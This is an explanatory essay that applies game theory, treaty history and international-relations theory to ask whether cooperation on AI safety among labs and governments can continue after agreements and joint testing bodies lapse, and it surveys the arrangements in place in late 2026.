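# Whether cooperation among AI labs or states can outlast its formal agreements and joint testing bodies

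## What can lapse, and what may be left

Cooperation on AI safety is joint work by AI companies (the "labs") and governments to find and limit the dangers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. It includes testing models before release, reporting accidents and attacks, and setting common standards. Some proposals would also cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Formal agreements are written commitments that named parties make to one another. They may be legally binding, like a treaty, or voluntary, like an accord or a pledge. Some of the work is done through joint testing bodies, which are organisations or networks that several parties use to test models and share the results.

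Agreements and testing bodies can lapse, in law or in practice, while the parties and the technology remain. No binding AI treaty has yet come into force and then lapsed, so most of the evidence on what keeps parties to their commitments afterward comes from arms control, alliances, competing firms and laboratory experiments. That evidence applies only partly to AI.

Suppose four labs test one another's models through a shared body. Before a release, each lab gives the body access to its new model. Testers on loan from the other three try to get the model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the body circulates the results, and the lab holds the model back until it has fixed what they found. The process delays each lab's release by some weeks and requires the lab to give up some secrecy. The body's mandate runs out on 31 December, and from then on no lab is obliged to take part.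 Each lab still has the staff, the methods and last year's results, and each has a model nearly ready. It must decide whether to continue testing without knowing what the other three have decided.

Under the mandate, each lab had promised to submit its models, and breached that obligation if it didn't. The test results gave each lab information about what the others were building and whether they had fixed the faults. Each lab also had an expectation that the others would comply next time too. These three things can end at different times. In the example, the obligation ends at midnight on 31 December. The information goes out of date more slowly, as the labs replace the models that the body tested. The expectation may outlast both, or it may have disappeared months earlier, when the labs noticed that nobody was working on a renewal.

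The parts of real treaties can also lapse separately. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 189 parties and no end date, so its obligation still stands. But the convention has no inspectorate, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating it, while Russia accuses the United States. The obligation has outlasted much of the expectation of compliance. Under New START, which capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, the information stopped first, when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty stayed in force until 2026.

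### Ways of ending

An agreement or a joint body can end in at least nine ways.

- Expiry: the agreed term runs out, as New START's did in February 2026.
- Withdrawal: one party leaves under an exit clause. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002.
- Termination: one party's notice ends the agreement for everybody. Japan's notice did this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships.
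- Suspension: a party stops performing without leaving, as Russia did in 2023.
- Replacement: a new agreement takes over. New START itself superseded an earlier treaty, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty.
- Revocation: a government cancels its own rule. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) recounts how President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, with its duties on developers, on his first day in office in January 2025.
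- Closure: the members wind a body up. Western governments closed CoCom, through which they had jointly controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, in 1994.
- Loss of funds: the US Congress stopped paying for its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and never repealed the law that had set it up.
- Disuse: the parties stop doing what they promised and nobody ends anything. The Paris Agreement on climate may be partway there, since by September 2025 only 57 of its 194 parties had filed the emissions plans due that February.

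Parties can also disagree about whether an agreement has ended. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States still treats it as bound by the treaty and in violation of it. It is even harder to establish when an agreement has lapsed through disuse, because no dated document marks the end.

### Two games

What a lab does after a lapse depends on what it stands to gain and what it expects the others to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, has two standard models that fit this situation. In both, each of two players chooses to cooperate (here, to keep submitting AI models for testing and holding back faulty ones) or to defect (to skip the tests and release early).

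| | Lab B cooperates | Lab B defects |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| Lab A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

With these payoffs the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and B is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Trust doesn't help in a single round, because a lab that is certain its rival will keep testing still gains by stopping.

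If the only change is that a lone defector gets 2 instead of 5, A does best by matching B. When B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. When B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. This is an assurance game, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and which one results depends on what each player expects the other to do. If A thinks that B will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* on average and defecting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* is above one half.

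A lab that expects an early release to win the market, and expects any harm to be small or to fall on others, is in the dilemma. A lab that thinks a rushed model could ruin its own future as well may be in the assurance game. The original table can show when one game becomes the other. Suppose that any defection, by one lab or both, carries a chance *c* of a disaster that leaves everyone with 0. The lone defector's average payoff is then 5(1 − *c*), which drops below the 3 for mutual cooperation once *c* passes 40 per cent.

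That bar is higher than some expert estimates of the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that many experts see around a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from future AI. It also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. The lone defector still averages 4.5 with *c* at 10 per cent and 3.75 with *c* at 25 per cent, so the game stays a prisoner's dilemma.

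But it is strange to score extinction at 0, the same as losing a commercial race. If it scores −15, three times as bad as sole leadership is good, a 10 per cent chance of it lowers the lone defector's average to exactly 3, and anything worse makes this an assurance game. Two labs that agree on the odds can therefore still be in different games if they disagree about how bad extinction would be. The game also depends on the size of the commitment. The experts' estimates are for AI development as a whole, and skipping one round of tests adds far less than 10 per cent to the risk. Routine testing duties are therefore probably closer to the prisoner's dilemma than a ban on building superintelligence would be.

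The fact that labs are racing doesn't show whether they are in an assurance game or a dilemma. Scher and colleagues describe developers who worry about catastrophe and race anyway as stuck in a collective action problem, and note that Elon Musk has explained his own participation by saying he believes the race would happen without him. In the terms used above, he puts *p* near zero, which makes defecting the better choice in both games. Scher and colleagues propose verification, so that each party can satisfy itself that the others have no secret projects. That would be enough in an assurance game, but a dilemma would also require something that makes defecting less rewarding.

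The effect of a lapse therefore depends on the game. In the assurance game, a lapse does harm only if it weakens the parties' confidence that the others will keep cooperating. In the dilemma, if a penalty limited what a lone defector could gain, the temptation to defect returns when the penalty ends. Labs and states deal with each other repeatedly, which can make cooperation worthwhile even in a dilemma, but only if they can see what the others did last time.

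### The arrangements in being in December 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told US agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the document is one page long and not legally enforceable, though its measures may later become law. Each company is to set up internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. It is also to have a team and then an outside auditor check those controls, and an independent committee of the board receive the reports.

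The Accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. An audit under the Accord informs a company's own board, and even if a rival sees the findings, it cannot easily compare them with its own. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the companies set on 3 December, all of which are for starting the arrangements. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet.

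The Paris call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November, and its official copies differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organisations, and leaves the call open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, leaving out Japan's Sakana AI. The Dutch copy also includes "verification", which the Canadian copy omits, among the matters that need urgent results.

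The duties in the Paris call are broader than those in the Accord. The signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating models, to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to share early warnings of serious incidents. Developers commit to having ways of shutting a model down, even during training and internal use, but they commit to supporting outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives a reluctant company plenty of room to refuse. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, says in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but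 without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he has nothing against the text, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

The nearest thing to a joint testing body among governments is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025. The British member, the AI Security Institute, reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on good practice in evaluation. The founding statement, which Canada's industry department (ISED) published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, lists what the institutes "plan" and "intend" to do but does not oblige any of them to test anything. The American member,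 also renamed, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it still works on tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the center.

The US government also reviews some models before release, under a voluntary scheme created by an order of 2 June 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leading companies met officials at the White House in August to discuss the rules. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticizes the White House's decision not to publish the resulting framework. Outsiders will find it hard to notice if the framework lapses, since they do not know what it requires.

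Two arrangements are looser. The first is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities in their models. The second is the talks between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reports that their leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. In September, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had agreed to a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

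| Arrangement | Parties | Main duties | Legal force | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | US president; Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Internal controls, checking team, outside auditor, board committee | Voluntary | No legal bar to stopping |
| Paris call | Nine governments and nine companies on the list from Government.nl | Common evaluation framework, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, incident warnings | Non-binding | No end date, exit clause or penalty |
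| Network of national institutes | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, UK, US | Shared methods and good practice in evaluation | Statement of intent | A member can stop taking part or lose its budget at home |
| US pre-release review | US government and participating developers | Access to models before release; full terms unpublished | Voluntary | Unpublished |
| Frontier Model Forum | Founders as above; Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 | Sharing of research and risk information | Private association; the terms of its sharing agreement are not public | Members can leave or stop paying |
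| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Talks and an incident channel | Political understanding | Either side can stop turning up |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed both the Accord and the Paris call. Google and Meta have signed only the Accord, and Microsoft only the Paris call. So if one of the two lapsed, most of its signatories could not fall back on the other.

These arrangements also contain little that can be legally terminated. A pledge with no end date cannot expire, and a company that isn't required to give notice can leave without telling anyone. If these arrangements lapse, it will most likely be through disuse, and the other parties may be slow to find out.

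### How comparable treaties end

A binding treaty on AI would have exit terms. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, has reviewed the precedents to see what those terms might look like. He assumes the NATO states and China sign a treaty capping the computing power used for training.

| Treaty | Term | Leaving | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years at least | Two years' notice, no reason needed; ends the treaty for all | Japan |
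| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | Notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea, disputed |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Notice, citing extraordinary events | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone (1985, 1987) | No end date | One year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody |
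| START (1991) | 15 years, extendable by five | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody; later treaties replaced it |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | One year's notice, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Twelve months' notice; no exit during an armed conflict | Nobody |

None of these treaties has criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. The drafters provided for a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose, but not for deciding when it has. This is a serious gap for AI, because most proposed limits are meant to be temporary.

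A treaty with no exit clause is harder to leave, but leaving is still possible. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end it by unanimous consent, and one party can leave if all of them meant to allow exit or if the nature of the treaty implies it. A party can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, if the change was unforeseen, removed an essential basis of its consent and radically transformed its remaining obligations. Finke suggests that one likely change of this kind would be an outside state gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. But negotiators who had read Finke would have foreseen that change, which would undermine the plea.

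Finke himself recommends a five-year treaty. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, and if the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice, citing extraordinary events. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre, which took about four months. If an outside state had just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and was starting to build the facility, a signatory that gave notice then would be free by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is relatively short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that the legal scholars Koremenos and Nau examined.

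This protects signatories against an outsider more than against each other. A signatory that already had its data centres could begin a larger run on the day its notice ran out. The others would have had four months to prepare, which may or may not be enough. Finke sees a similar weakness in any fixed end date, because developers who expect no renewal can spend the last stretch of the treaty preparing for the race after it, even while its obligations are still in force. He also assumes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and that a violation would have only minor material consequences. If he is right, the legal end of such a treaty might remove less of the reason to comply than it seems to, provided that states still cared about their reputations on that point afterwards.

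### Four answers

There are four main views on what keeps the parties cooperating after a formal arrangement lapses. The first is that cooperation depends on institutions, meaning the rules, monitoring and penalties that an agreement or organisation supplies, and decays without them. The second is that shared identity sustains cooperation, because parties that see themselves as members of one group, and care about its other members or its common goal, continue without being forced to. The third is that norms, or shared expectations about how members of a group ought to behave, can outlast the agreement that stated them because most members follow them as long as others do. The fourth is that cooperation depends on interests, so parties cooperate while it benefits them and stop when it no longer does, whatever they have signed or call themselves.

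## The view that institutions sustain cooperation

The American political scientist Robert Keohane makes the fullest argument for this view in *After Hegemony* (1984). He accepts the Realist assumptions that states pursue their own interests and that no government above them enforces their promises. Realists usually conclude that cooperation will be rare. Keohane argues that even purely selfish governments would build institutions to help them cooperate, and would often follow the rules when they could gain by breaking one.

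He calls these institutions regimes, meaning the principles, norms, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge on a given subject. A regime often has a treaty and an organisation at its centre, but it also includes the habits and contacts that develop around them. His main example is the trade regime under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar treaty that limited tariffs and discrimination between trading partners.

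Keohane explains why selfish governments need regimes by borrowing the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. The seller knows whether the car is bad and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers less for any car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell, and sales that would have suited both sides never happen. Governments have the same problem when they can't tell which partners will keep their word, and so do AI labs. From outside, a lab that tested its model for six weeks looks much like one that tested it for two days, so a rival will trust both labs' promises less.

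### What an institution adds

A rule defines what counts as a breach. If four labs have only an understanding that they will test carefully, one that cuts its testing from six weeks to two can say it is still being careful. Under GATT, a discriminatory tariff became a treaty violation, and other members were justified in retaliating. Keohane has some evidence that this mattered. When American governments wanted to protect manufacturers in the 1970s and early 1980s, they mostly negotiated "voluntary" limits with the exporting countries. Import quotas would have been simpler and brought in more money, but they would have openly broken GATT's rules. The example also shows that a government can get much of what it wants without formally breaking an agreement.

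Rules are of little use if nobody can see who follows them, and Keohane regards supplying information as the most important thing that regimes do. An organisation's secretariat can give all members roughly the same facts. Officials who work together for years also learn what their counterparts are likely to do, and sometimes see papers they aren't supposed to. Open governments therefore have an advantage. A government that hides how it makes decisions will struggle to convince anyone that it means to keep a promise, and the same should hold for a secretive lab.

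Keohane notes that weak states have more reason than strong ones to join research-sharing schemes, since they have much to gain and little to give, but that such schemes fail without the strong states. Joint testing among AI labs faces a similar problem. A lab that trails the field would learn a great deal from testing the leader's model, but the leader would learn less in return, so it needs some other reason to take part.

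Institutions can give members a reason to comply by linking issues. Keohane imagines a government whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts want protection from imports. A quota might be worth having on its own, but the government also wants other countries to buy its semiconductors, and because GATT covers both products, the quota puts those sales at risk. Institutions can also offer benefits that only members receive. The International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries set up after the oil crisis of 1973–74, reserved its emergency oil-sharing scheme for members. A joint testing body could likewise share its warnings about new attacks only with labs that submit their models. Withholding the warnings would be a useful penalty because the other labs would lose almost nothing by imposing it.

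Institutions also make bargaining easier. A standing body gives its members a place to meet, a staff to draft proposals and rules they needn't renegotiate for each new problem. If the four labs discovered a new kind of dangerous capability, they would have to agree only on how to test for it, because the body's rules would already cover access, secrecy and who pays.

Together these functions make the future matter more, because a party that expects to deal with the same partners under the same rules has something to lose by cheating today. Keohane illustrates this with two prisoners who belong to the Mafia. Each could go free by confessing, but each stays silent because he expects the Mafia to kill him if he talks.

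States could get some of this from a treaty text and regular meetings. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, ask why states so often set up formal organisations as well, and identify centralization and independence as the key properties. In the four-lab example, centralization means that one body runs the tests and collects the results, so they are comparable. Independence means that no lab controls what the body reports. The White House Accord has little centralization, since each company hires its own auditor, and its degree of independence will depend on what those auditors can do when their clients object.

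An institution's members have to punish violations themselves, because no authority above them does. Keohane admits that they are often reluctant, since retaliation also hurts the party that retaliates. By the time he wrote, GATT members had used the treaty's provisions for retaliation once, without success. He thinks reputation matters more. Everybody shares the harm from a bad precedent, so a selfish government can ignore most of it, but a government that earns a bad reputation gets worse terms on its own next agreement. However, a breach damages a government's reputation only if others notice it.

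### How likely discovery has to be

The prisoner's dilemma set out earlier can show how much information is enough. A lone defector gets T = 5, mutual cooperation gives each lab R = 3, and mutual defection gives each P = 1. The two labs now play one round per release cycle, with no last round. Each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff in this one, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. If one lab defects, the other finds out in that round with probability *q*, and if it finds out, it defects in every later round.

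Cheating once gains a lab T − R straight away. If the other lab finds out, the cheat gets P instead of R in every later period. That loss is worth δ(R − P) in the next period, δ²(R − P) in the one after, and so on, which adds up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Since the loss follows only with probability *q*, cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

*q* × δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R,

or, rearranged,

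*q* ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ] × [(T − R)/(R − P)].

The same condition applies to a lab that plans to cheat in every period until someone catches it, because the risk and potential gain are the same each time.

Cheating gains a lab 2. If δ = 0.8, a lab that is caught loses 0.8 × 2/0.2 = 8, so the chance of discovery must be at least 2/8, or 0.25, for cooperation to hold. Suppose that a joint testing body detects a breach with probability 0.6, and that without it each lab can only watch the other's public conduct, which reveals a breach with probability 0.15. With the body, a lab that cheats expects to lose 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, which is more than it gains, and cooperation holds. After the body lapses, the expected loss is only 0.15 × 8 = 1.2, and cooperation fails. The labs' values and the profits from an early release have not changed, but each lab is now less able to detect a breach by the other.

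The two detection probabilities are illustrations, and so is the discount factor, which matters just as much.

| Discount factor δ | Lowest sufficient *q* | With the joint body (*q* = 0.6) | With private watching (*q* = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | Fails | Fails |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | Fails | Fails |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | Holds | Fails |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | Holds | Fails |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | Holds | Holds |

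The testing body affects whether labs cooperate only when δ is between about 0.63 and 0.87. Less patient labs cheat even while it operates, and more patient ones keep cooperating without it. A lab that thinks the next release will decide the whole race has a low δ, and no realistic amount of testing would restrain it. The payoffs affect the thresholds only through the ratio of the two gaps between them, so Keohane's version of the dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3 and 2 instead of 5, 3 and 1, gives the same thresholds.

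The condition rests on several assumptions, some of which are doubtful for AI. Both labs must know *q*. The victim must be unable to work out from its own losses that the other lab cheated, which seems reasonable, since a lab can lose customers for many reasons. There must also be no false alarms. If a body wrongly reported a breach in one period out of twenty, a rule of permanent punishment would end cooperation after twenty periods on average, even if nobody cheated. Real parties would probably use milder punishments for this reason, which would require a higher *q*.

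The threat to stop cooperating must also be believable. It is believable between two labs, because once one defects for good, the other does best by defecting too. It is less clearly believable among four, because if one lab skips its tests, the other three must decide whether to abandon a scheme that still benefits them, and each may prefer to leave the punishment to the others. Excluding the cheat from shared warnings would be easier, but the labs would also lose that option if the joint testing body closed.

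### What a known end date does

The condition assumes that there is no last round, but the joint body's mandate in the example ends on 31 December. Suppose that the labs release models once a quarter. From January they will have only private watching, which at 0.15 isn't enough to sustain cooperation, so each expects the other to defect from then on whatever happens before. A lab caught cheating in the fourth quarter therefore has no future cooperation to lose, and both labs cheat. The same reasoning then applies to the third quarter, the second and the first, so on this logic cooperation never starts.

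The labs will still be dealing with each other in January, so whether cooperation unravels depends on what they expect then. If δ were 0.9, private watching would be enough to keep them cooperating after the lapse. A lab caught cheating in the fourth quarter would then have years of cooperation to lose, so the end date would do little harm.

Keohane doubts that players reason all the way back from the last round to the first. He cites the political scientist Russell Hardin's argument that rational players would not make such contorted and self-defeating calculations, and adds that he finds it hard to believe ordinary players would. He is surely right about a treaty with decades to run, but when a lab's mandate ends next month, one or two steps of the argument are enough. The more modest prediction is that cooperation weakens near the end, which is also what Finke fears from developers who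 expect no renewal.

An uncertain end does less damage because no round is known to be the last. Suppose the body has no fixed term, but after each period there is a 10 per cent chance that it closes and cooperation ends with it. The labs then weigh the next period's cooperation at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the required *q* rises from 0.25 to about 0.39, which is still below the body's 0.6. The chance of closure would have to exceed about 22 per cent per period before the labs stopped cooperating ahead of the closure.

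Drafters of AI agreements therefore have a reason to prefer open-ended terms, or to settle renewal well before a term runs out. The White House Accord and the Paris call have no end dates, but national testing institutes depend on budgets that their governments can cut. If labs come to think that a cut is likely, some of the harm to cooperation occurs before the cut is made.

### Institutions that outlive their origins

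Keohane wrote when many scholars expected economic cooperation to fall apart. The dominant theory held that cooperation depended on a hegemon, a single state with "the ability to make and enforce the rules" (Keohane, 2016, *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*). The United States had been that state after 1945, but by the 1970s its lead was shrinking. Yet GATT and the International Monetary Fund survived, though weakened, and trade among the industrial countries kept growing in most years.

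Keohane argues that a regime is easier to maintain than to create. Governments building one must overcome, without its help, the uncertainty and difficulty of bargaining that regimes exist to reduce. Once the regime is running, it produces information that makes further cooperation easier, and its members know how hard it would be to replace. A government may therefore keep to rules that it would not agree to now. Keohane draws on the economist Oliver Williamson's model of cooperation among a few large firms. The model has two stable states, one with much communication and cooperation and one with little of either. Firms need much better conditions to enter the cooperative state than to stay in it.

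This is mostly a reason for pessimism about lapses. Keohane explains how a regime can survive after the conditions that produced it have gone, but a lapse removes the regime's own agreement or organisation. If a testing body was keeping the parties in Williamson's cooperative state, they may fall into the other one when it closes, and conditions good enough to keep it open may not be good enough to rebuild it. A one-year gap in its funding could then do lasting damage, even if the money came back.

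A regime is wider than its treaty and, as Keohane's definition allows, can survive in the habits and contacts of the officials who ran it. But if institutionalists treat any cooperation that continues after the treaty lapses as proof that the regime survives, no evidence could count against their theory. The view can be tested only in a narrower form, which is that the parties kept cooperating because of the rules, monitoring and penalties that a particular agreement or body supplied.

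Later scholars have studied when organisations are hard to close, a property they call institutional stickiness. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) distinguishes four mechanisms. When an organisation's original purpose disappears, members may find a new use for its valuable assets, or its staff may seek new tasks. When an organisation performs badly, members may tolerate it because replacing it would be difficult and uncertain, or its staff may resist closure. NATO after the Cold War illustrates the first two mechanisms. Its members still wanted its command structure and used it for crisis management, while its officials joined Washington in arguing that the alliance had to act outside its old area or cease to exist.

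All four mechanisms can fail. Members of the League of Nations, the interwar organisation for collective security, decided that its failures justified the effort of building the United Nations to replace it. The International Refugee Organization still had working assets when its members closed it, but they judged that the need for it was passing and disregarded what they had already spent. The staff of both organisations could do little to prevent this. Such closures are unusual, since major organisations have ceased to exist at less than a third of the rate of minor ones.

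The statistical evidence favours the mechanisms that depend on staff. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, analysed the survival of 150 international organisations between 1815 and 2014. Of the factors they tested, only the size of the secretariat was significantly related to whether an organisation died without a successor. Wars, economic crises, shifts in power among the members, and flexible treaty terms such as escape clauses and amendment procedures were not. The finding doesn't prove that staff keep organisations alive, because powerful states may give large staffs to the organisations they already intend to keep. Debre and Dijkstra leave that question open.

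Keohane's argument that institutions last because they are hard to rebuild also has a limit. That difficulty matters only to members who want a replacement, and the members of the Warsaw Pact in 1991 wanted no successor at all. The difficulty of rebuilding a testing body therefore discourages governments that would like a better one from abandoning it, but does little to keep governments that no longer want joint tests.

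This is fairly discouraging for AI. The body in the four-lab example borrows testers from its members, so it has few employees of its own who would fight to keep it open. The White House Accord creates no joint staff.

A surviving organisation doesn't guarantee surviving cooperation either. Dijkstra and Debre cite research that found many international economic organisations to be "zombies", which still operate but make no progress on their mandates. A testing body could likewise survive by moving to work that no member objects to, such as writing vocabulary standards. Its *q* for a skipped safety test would then be close to zero, and on the institutional view the labs should behave as though it had closed.

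### What should happen after a lapse

If institutions are what sustain cooperation, cooperation should decline after a lapse as the parties become less able to observe one another's conduct. The decline may not start immediately, because December's test results stay useful for a while. As those results go out of date, *q* falls from 0.6 towards 0.15. Cooperation should start to decline once *q* drops below 0.25, or sooner if the labs expect that drop.

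The condition also shows which commitments should fail first. With δ = 0.8 and *q* = 0.15, a lab that cheats loses an average of 1.2 through discovery, so a commitment survives the lapse if a lab would gain less than that by breaking it. A lab gains little by withholding a report about an attack that has already happened, so labs might continue to share such reports for years. They have a much stronger incentive to release a finished AI model they had agreed to hold back. The game-theoretic model predicts a sudden collapse for any single commitment between two labs, but many commitments across many labs would break at different points, so the overall result would look like a gradual decline.

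A substitute source of information would stop the decline if it kept *q* above the threshold, even without a new agreement. Governments often replace formal arrangements with looser ones. In *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, Vabulas and Snidal (2014) argue that states turn to informal bodies when they need more flexibility, speed or ambiguity, or weaker enforcement. Such a body can keep officials talking and help them settle on a common approach. But if the members chose it because it enforces less, it may give them little information about who is cheating, and regular meetings could continue for some time after cooperation had stopped.

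The institutional view would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if parties kept burdensome commitments for years after an agreement lapsed, even when their rivals had little chance of catching a breach. One obvious possible explanation is that parties care what happens to the other lab, which the view's condition for cooperation gives no weight.

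## The view that shared identity sustains cooperation

The fullest argument that parties can come to care about each other comes from research on neighbouring states that no longer prepare for war against one another. The political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues studied such states in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957). They called a group of states a security community if its members could count on settling their disputes without fighting. Deutsch called the community pluralistic if its members stayed independent instead of merging under one government, as the American states did. Only pluralistic communities are relevant to AI, since neither the labs nor the governments are about to merge.

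Deutsch thought that people who trade, travel and settle across a border gradually develop a "we-feeling". By this he meant mutual sympathy and trust, some identification with the other side's interests, and success in predicting what the other side will do. He tried to measure it by counting transactions. Adler and Barnett object in *Security Communities* (1998) that such counts miss the relationships the transactions create. Two countries can trade a great deal and still distrust each other.

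Adler and Barnett rebuilt the theory in three tiers. In the first, something gives states a reason to coordinate, such as a common threat or a new technology. In the second, they deal with each other more often, partly through joint organisations, and learn how the others see the world. Strong and successful states also attract others that hope to share their security and wealth. In the third, the states come to trust each other, think of themselves as a group, and stop expecting war with one another.

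Adler and Barnett define trust as believing in another party despite uncertainty about what it will do. States that lack trust set up third parties to check whether everyone is honouring the agreements. These monitoring bodies matter less as trust grows, and Adler and Barnett treat dismantling one as a sign of trust. The closure of a joint testing body could therefore be good news. But members also close such bodies when they lose interest, and outsiders might not know why a body had closed until a member had a strong reason to cheat.

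Keohane assumes that the parties are selfish, but Wendt (1994), in *Collective Identity Formation and the International State*, argues that states' dealings with each other can change their identities and interests. If the same is true of labs, a lab that joined a testing body only to watch its rivals might come to care somewhat about how they fare after lending them testers for five years. The obligation to submit models would still end when the agreement expired, but the labs might need it less to keep cooperating than they did when they signed.

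### What a shared identity changes

A shared identity could affect a lab's decision by changing what it wants, how it reasons or what it expects from other labs. These effects are easy to confuse, and some depend more on information than others.

George Akerlof, whose account of the used-car market Keohane borrowed, later studied the effect on what people want with the economist Rachel Kranton. Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, write the utility of a person *j*, meaning how well off she is by her own standards, as

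U*ⱼ* = U*ⱼ*(a*ⱼ*, a₋*ⱼ*, I*ⱼ*),

where a*ⱼ* stands for her own actions, a₋*ⱼ* for everyone else's and I*ⱼ* for her identity, or self-image. Her self-image depends on the social categories she places herself and others in, and on how well everybody's behaviour matches what those categories prescribe. Akerlof and Kranton assume that people follow these prescriptions mostly to protect their self-image, rather than to avoid punishment. An engineer who thinks of herself as a safety researcher would therefore lose something by skipping a test, even if nobody could ever find out.

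Shared identity can also lead people to care about what other members of their group receive. Akerlof and Kranton cite experiments in which people gave larger rewards to strangers who shared an arbitrary label with them, even when the choices were anonymous. But those choices did not affect the givers' own payoffs, whereas a lab that delays a release gives up revenue.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a different idea, team reasoning, in which a member of a group asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" A lab reasoning individually will defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but a lab using team reasoning compares the pair's combined payoffs. These are 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so the lab cooperates. It needn't be fond of its rival to reason this way. Team reasoning also helps in the assurance game, where two labs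 that cared about each other might still both stop testing because each expected the other to stop.

But a team reasoner can be exploited. If lab B is certain to defect, the pair still gets more when A cooperates (5) than when A defects (2), so a lab that looked only at the combined payoff would keep testing while its rival took all the gains. Sugden avoids this by requiring assurance that the other members are also reasoning as a team.

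Finally, a shared identity may only make a lab more confident that fellow members will return its cooperation, without changing what it wants or how it reasons. That confidence could be enough for cooperation in the assurance game, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When the parties meet repeatedly, it could make them more patient. Adler and Barnett distinguish communities from looser associations partly by their "diffuse reciprocity", in which members don't insist on an immediate return for each favour.

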